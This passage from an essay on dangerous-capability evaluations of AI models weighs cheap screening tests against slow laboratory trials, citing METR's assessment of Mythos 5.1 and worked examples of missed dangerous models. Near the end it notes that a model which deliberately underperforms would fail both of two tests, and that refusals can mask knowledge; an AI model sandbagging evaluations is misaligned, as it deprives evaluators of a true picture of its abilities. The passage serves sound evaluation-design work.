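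The balance had shifted further by September, when METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 for its system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. METR relied mainly on background on earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR's own tests only complemented this evidence. Once every model passes an evaluator's screening test, the evaluator has to build a harder test or rely more on what the developer reports.

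### When a cheap screen is good enough

One argument for quicker tests is that nobody can run the slower ones often enough. The laboratory trial took 153 people and eight weeks. Two of the companies whose models it used released new ones before it ended, and the results came out six months after that. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for only ten business days. Evaluators who accepted nothing short of a laboratory trial could draw no conclusions about any current model.

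In the invented example, the screen saves evaluators 62 of 100 expensive tests and still sends 18 of the 20 dangerous models on for further testing. Evaluators could be more cautious by lowering the pass mark, so that they clear only models that do very badly. If one dangerous model and 40 harmless ones then failed the screen, evaluators would run 59 expensive tests instead of 38, but would miss one dangerous model instead of two. For catastrophic risks, catching that additional dangerous model is probably worth the 21 extra tests.

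This defense works only if dangerous models rarely fail the screen, so evaluators have to measure how often they do. The best way is to run the screen on models that have shown the dangerous ability, or a safe stand-in for it, and count how many fail. Rating the screen and the dangerous task on detailed demand scales could also show that the screen requires something the task doesn't, such as recalling an obscure number. In that case, failing the screen is no reason to clear a model.

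A screen also has to test the model as people will use it. If users have a search tool, the test should include one. Evaluators should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses to answer may still have the knowledge and provide it to someone who gets past the refusal. A pass means less if the developer has trained the model on the questions, as does a failure if the developer has used them to remove knowledge.

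Adding a second test may help less than expected, because both tests can miss the same dangerous models. If each test misses 10% of dangerous models, and the misses are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. But a model that refuses all questions about viruses will score low on both tests, and so will one that deliberately underperforms. Two written virology tests are likely to miss mostly the same models. A written test and a practical task would probably have fewer misses in common.

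Screening is most useful when most models are harmless and many of them fail the screen. Once nearly every new model passes, the screen clears almost none of them, and evaluators must rely on the expensive tests. The Mythos 5 result suggests this is happening with software tasks. When it does, a pass should lead to more testing or to safeguards, even though many models that pass would turn out to be harmless.
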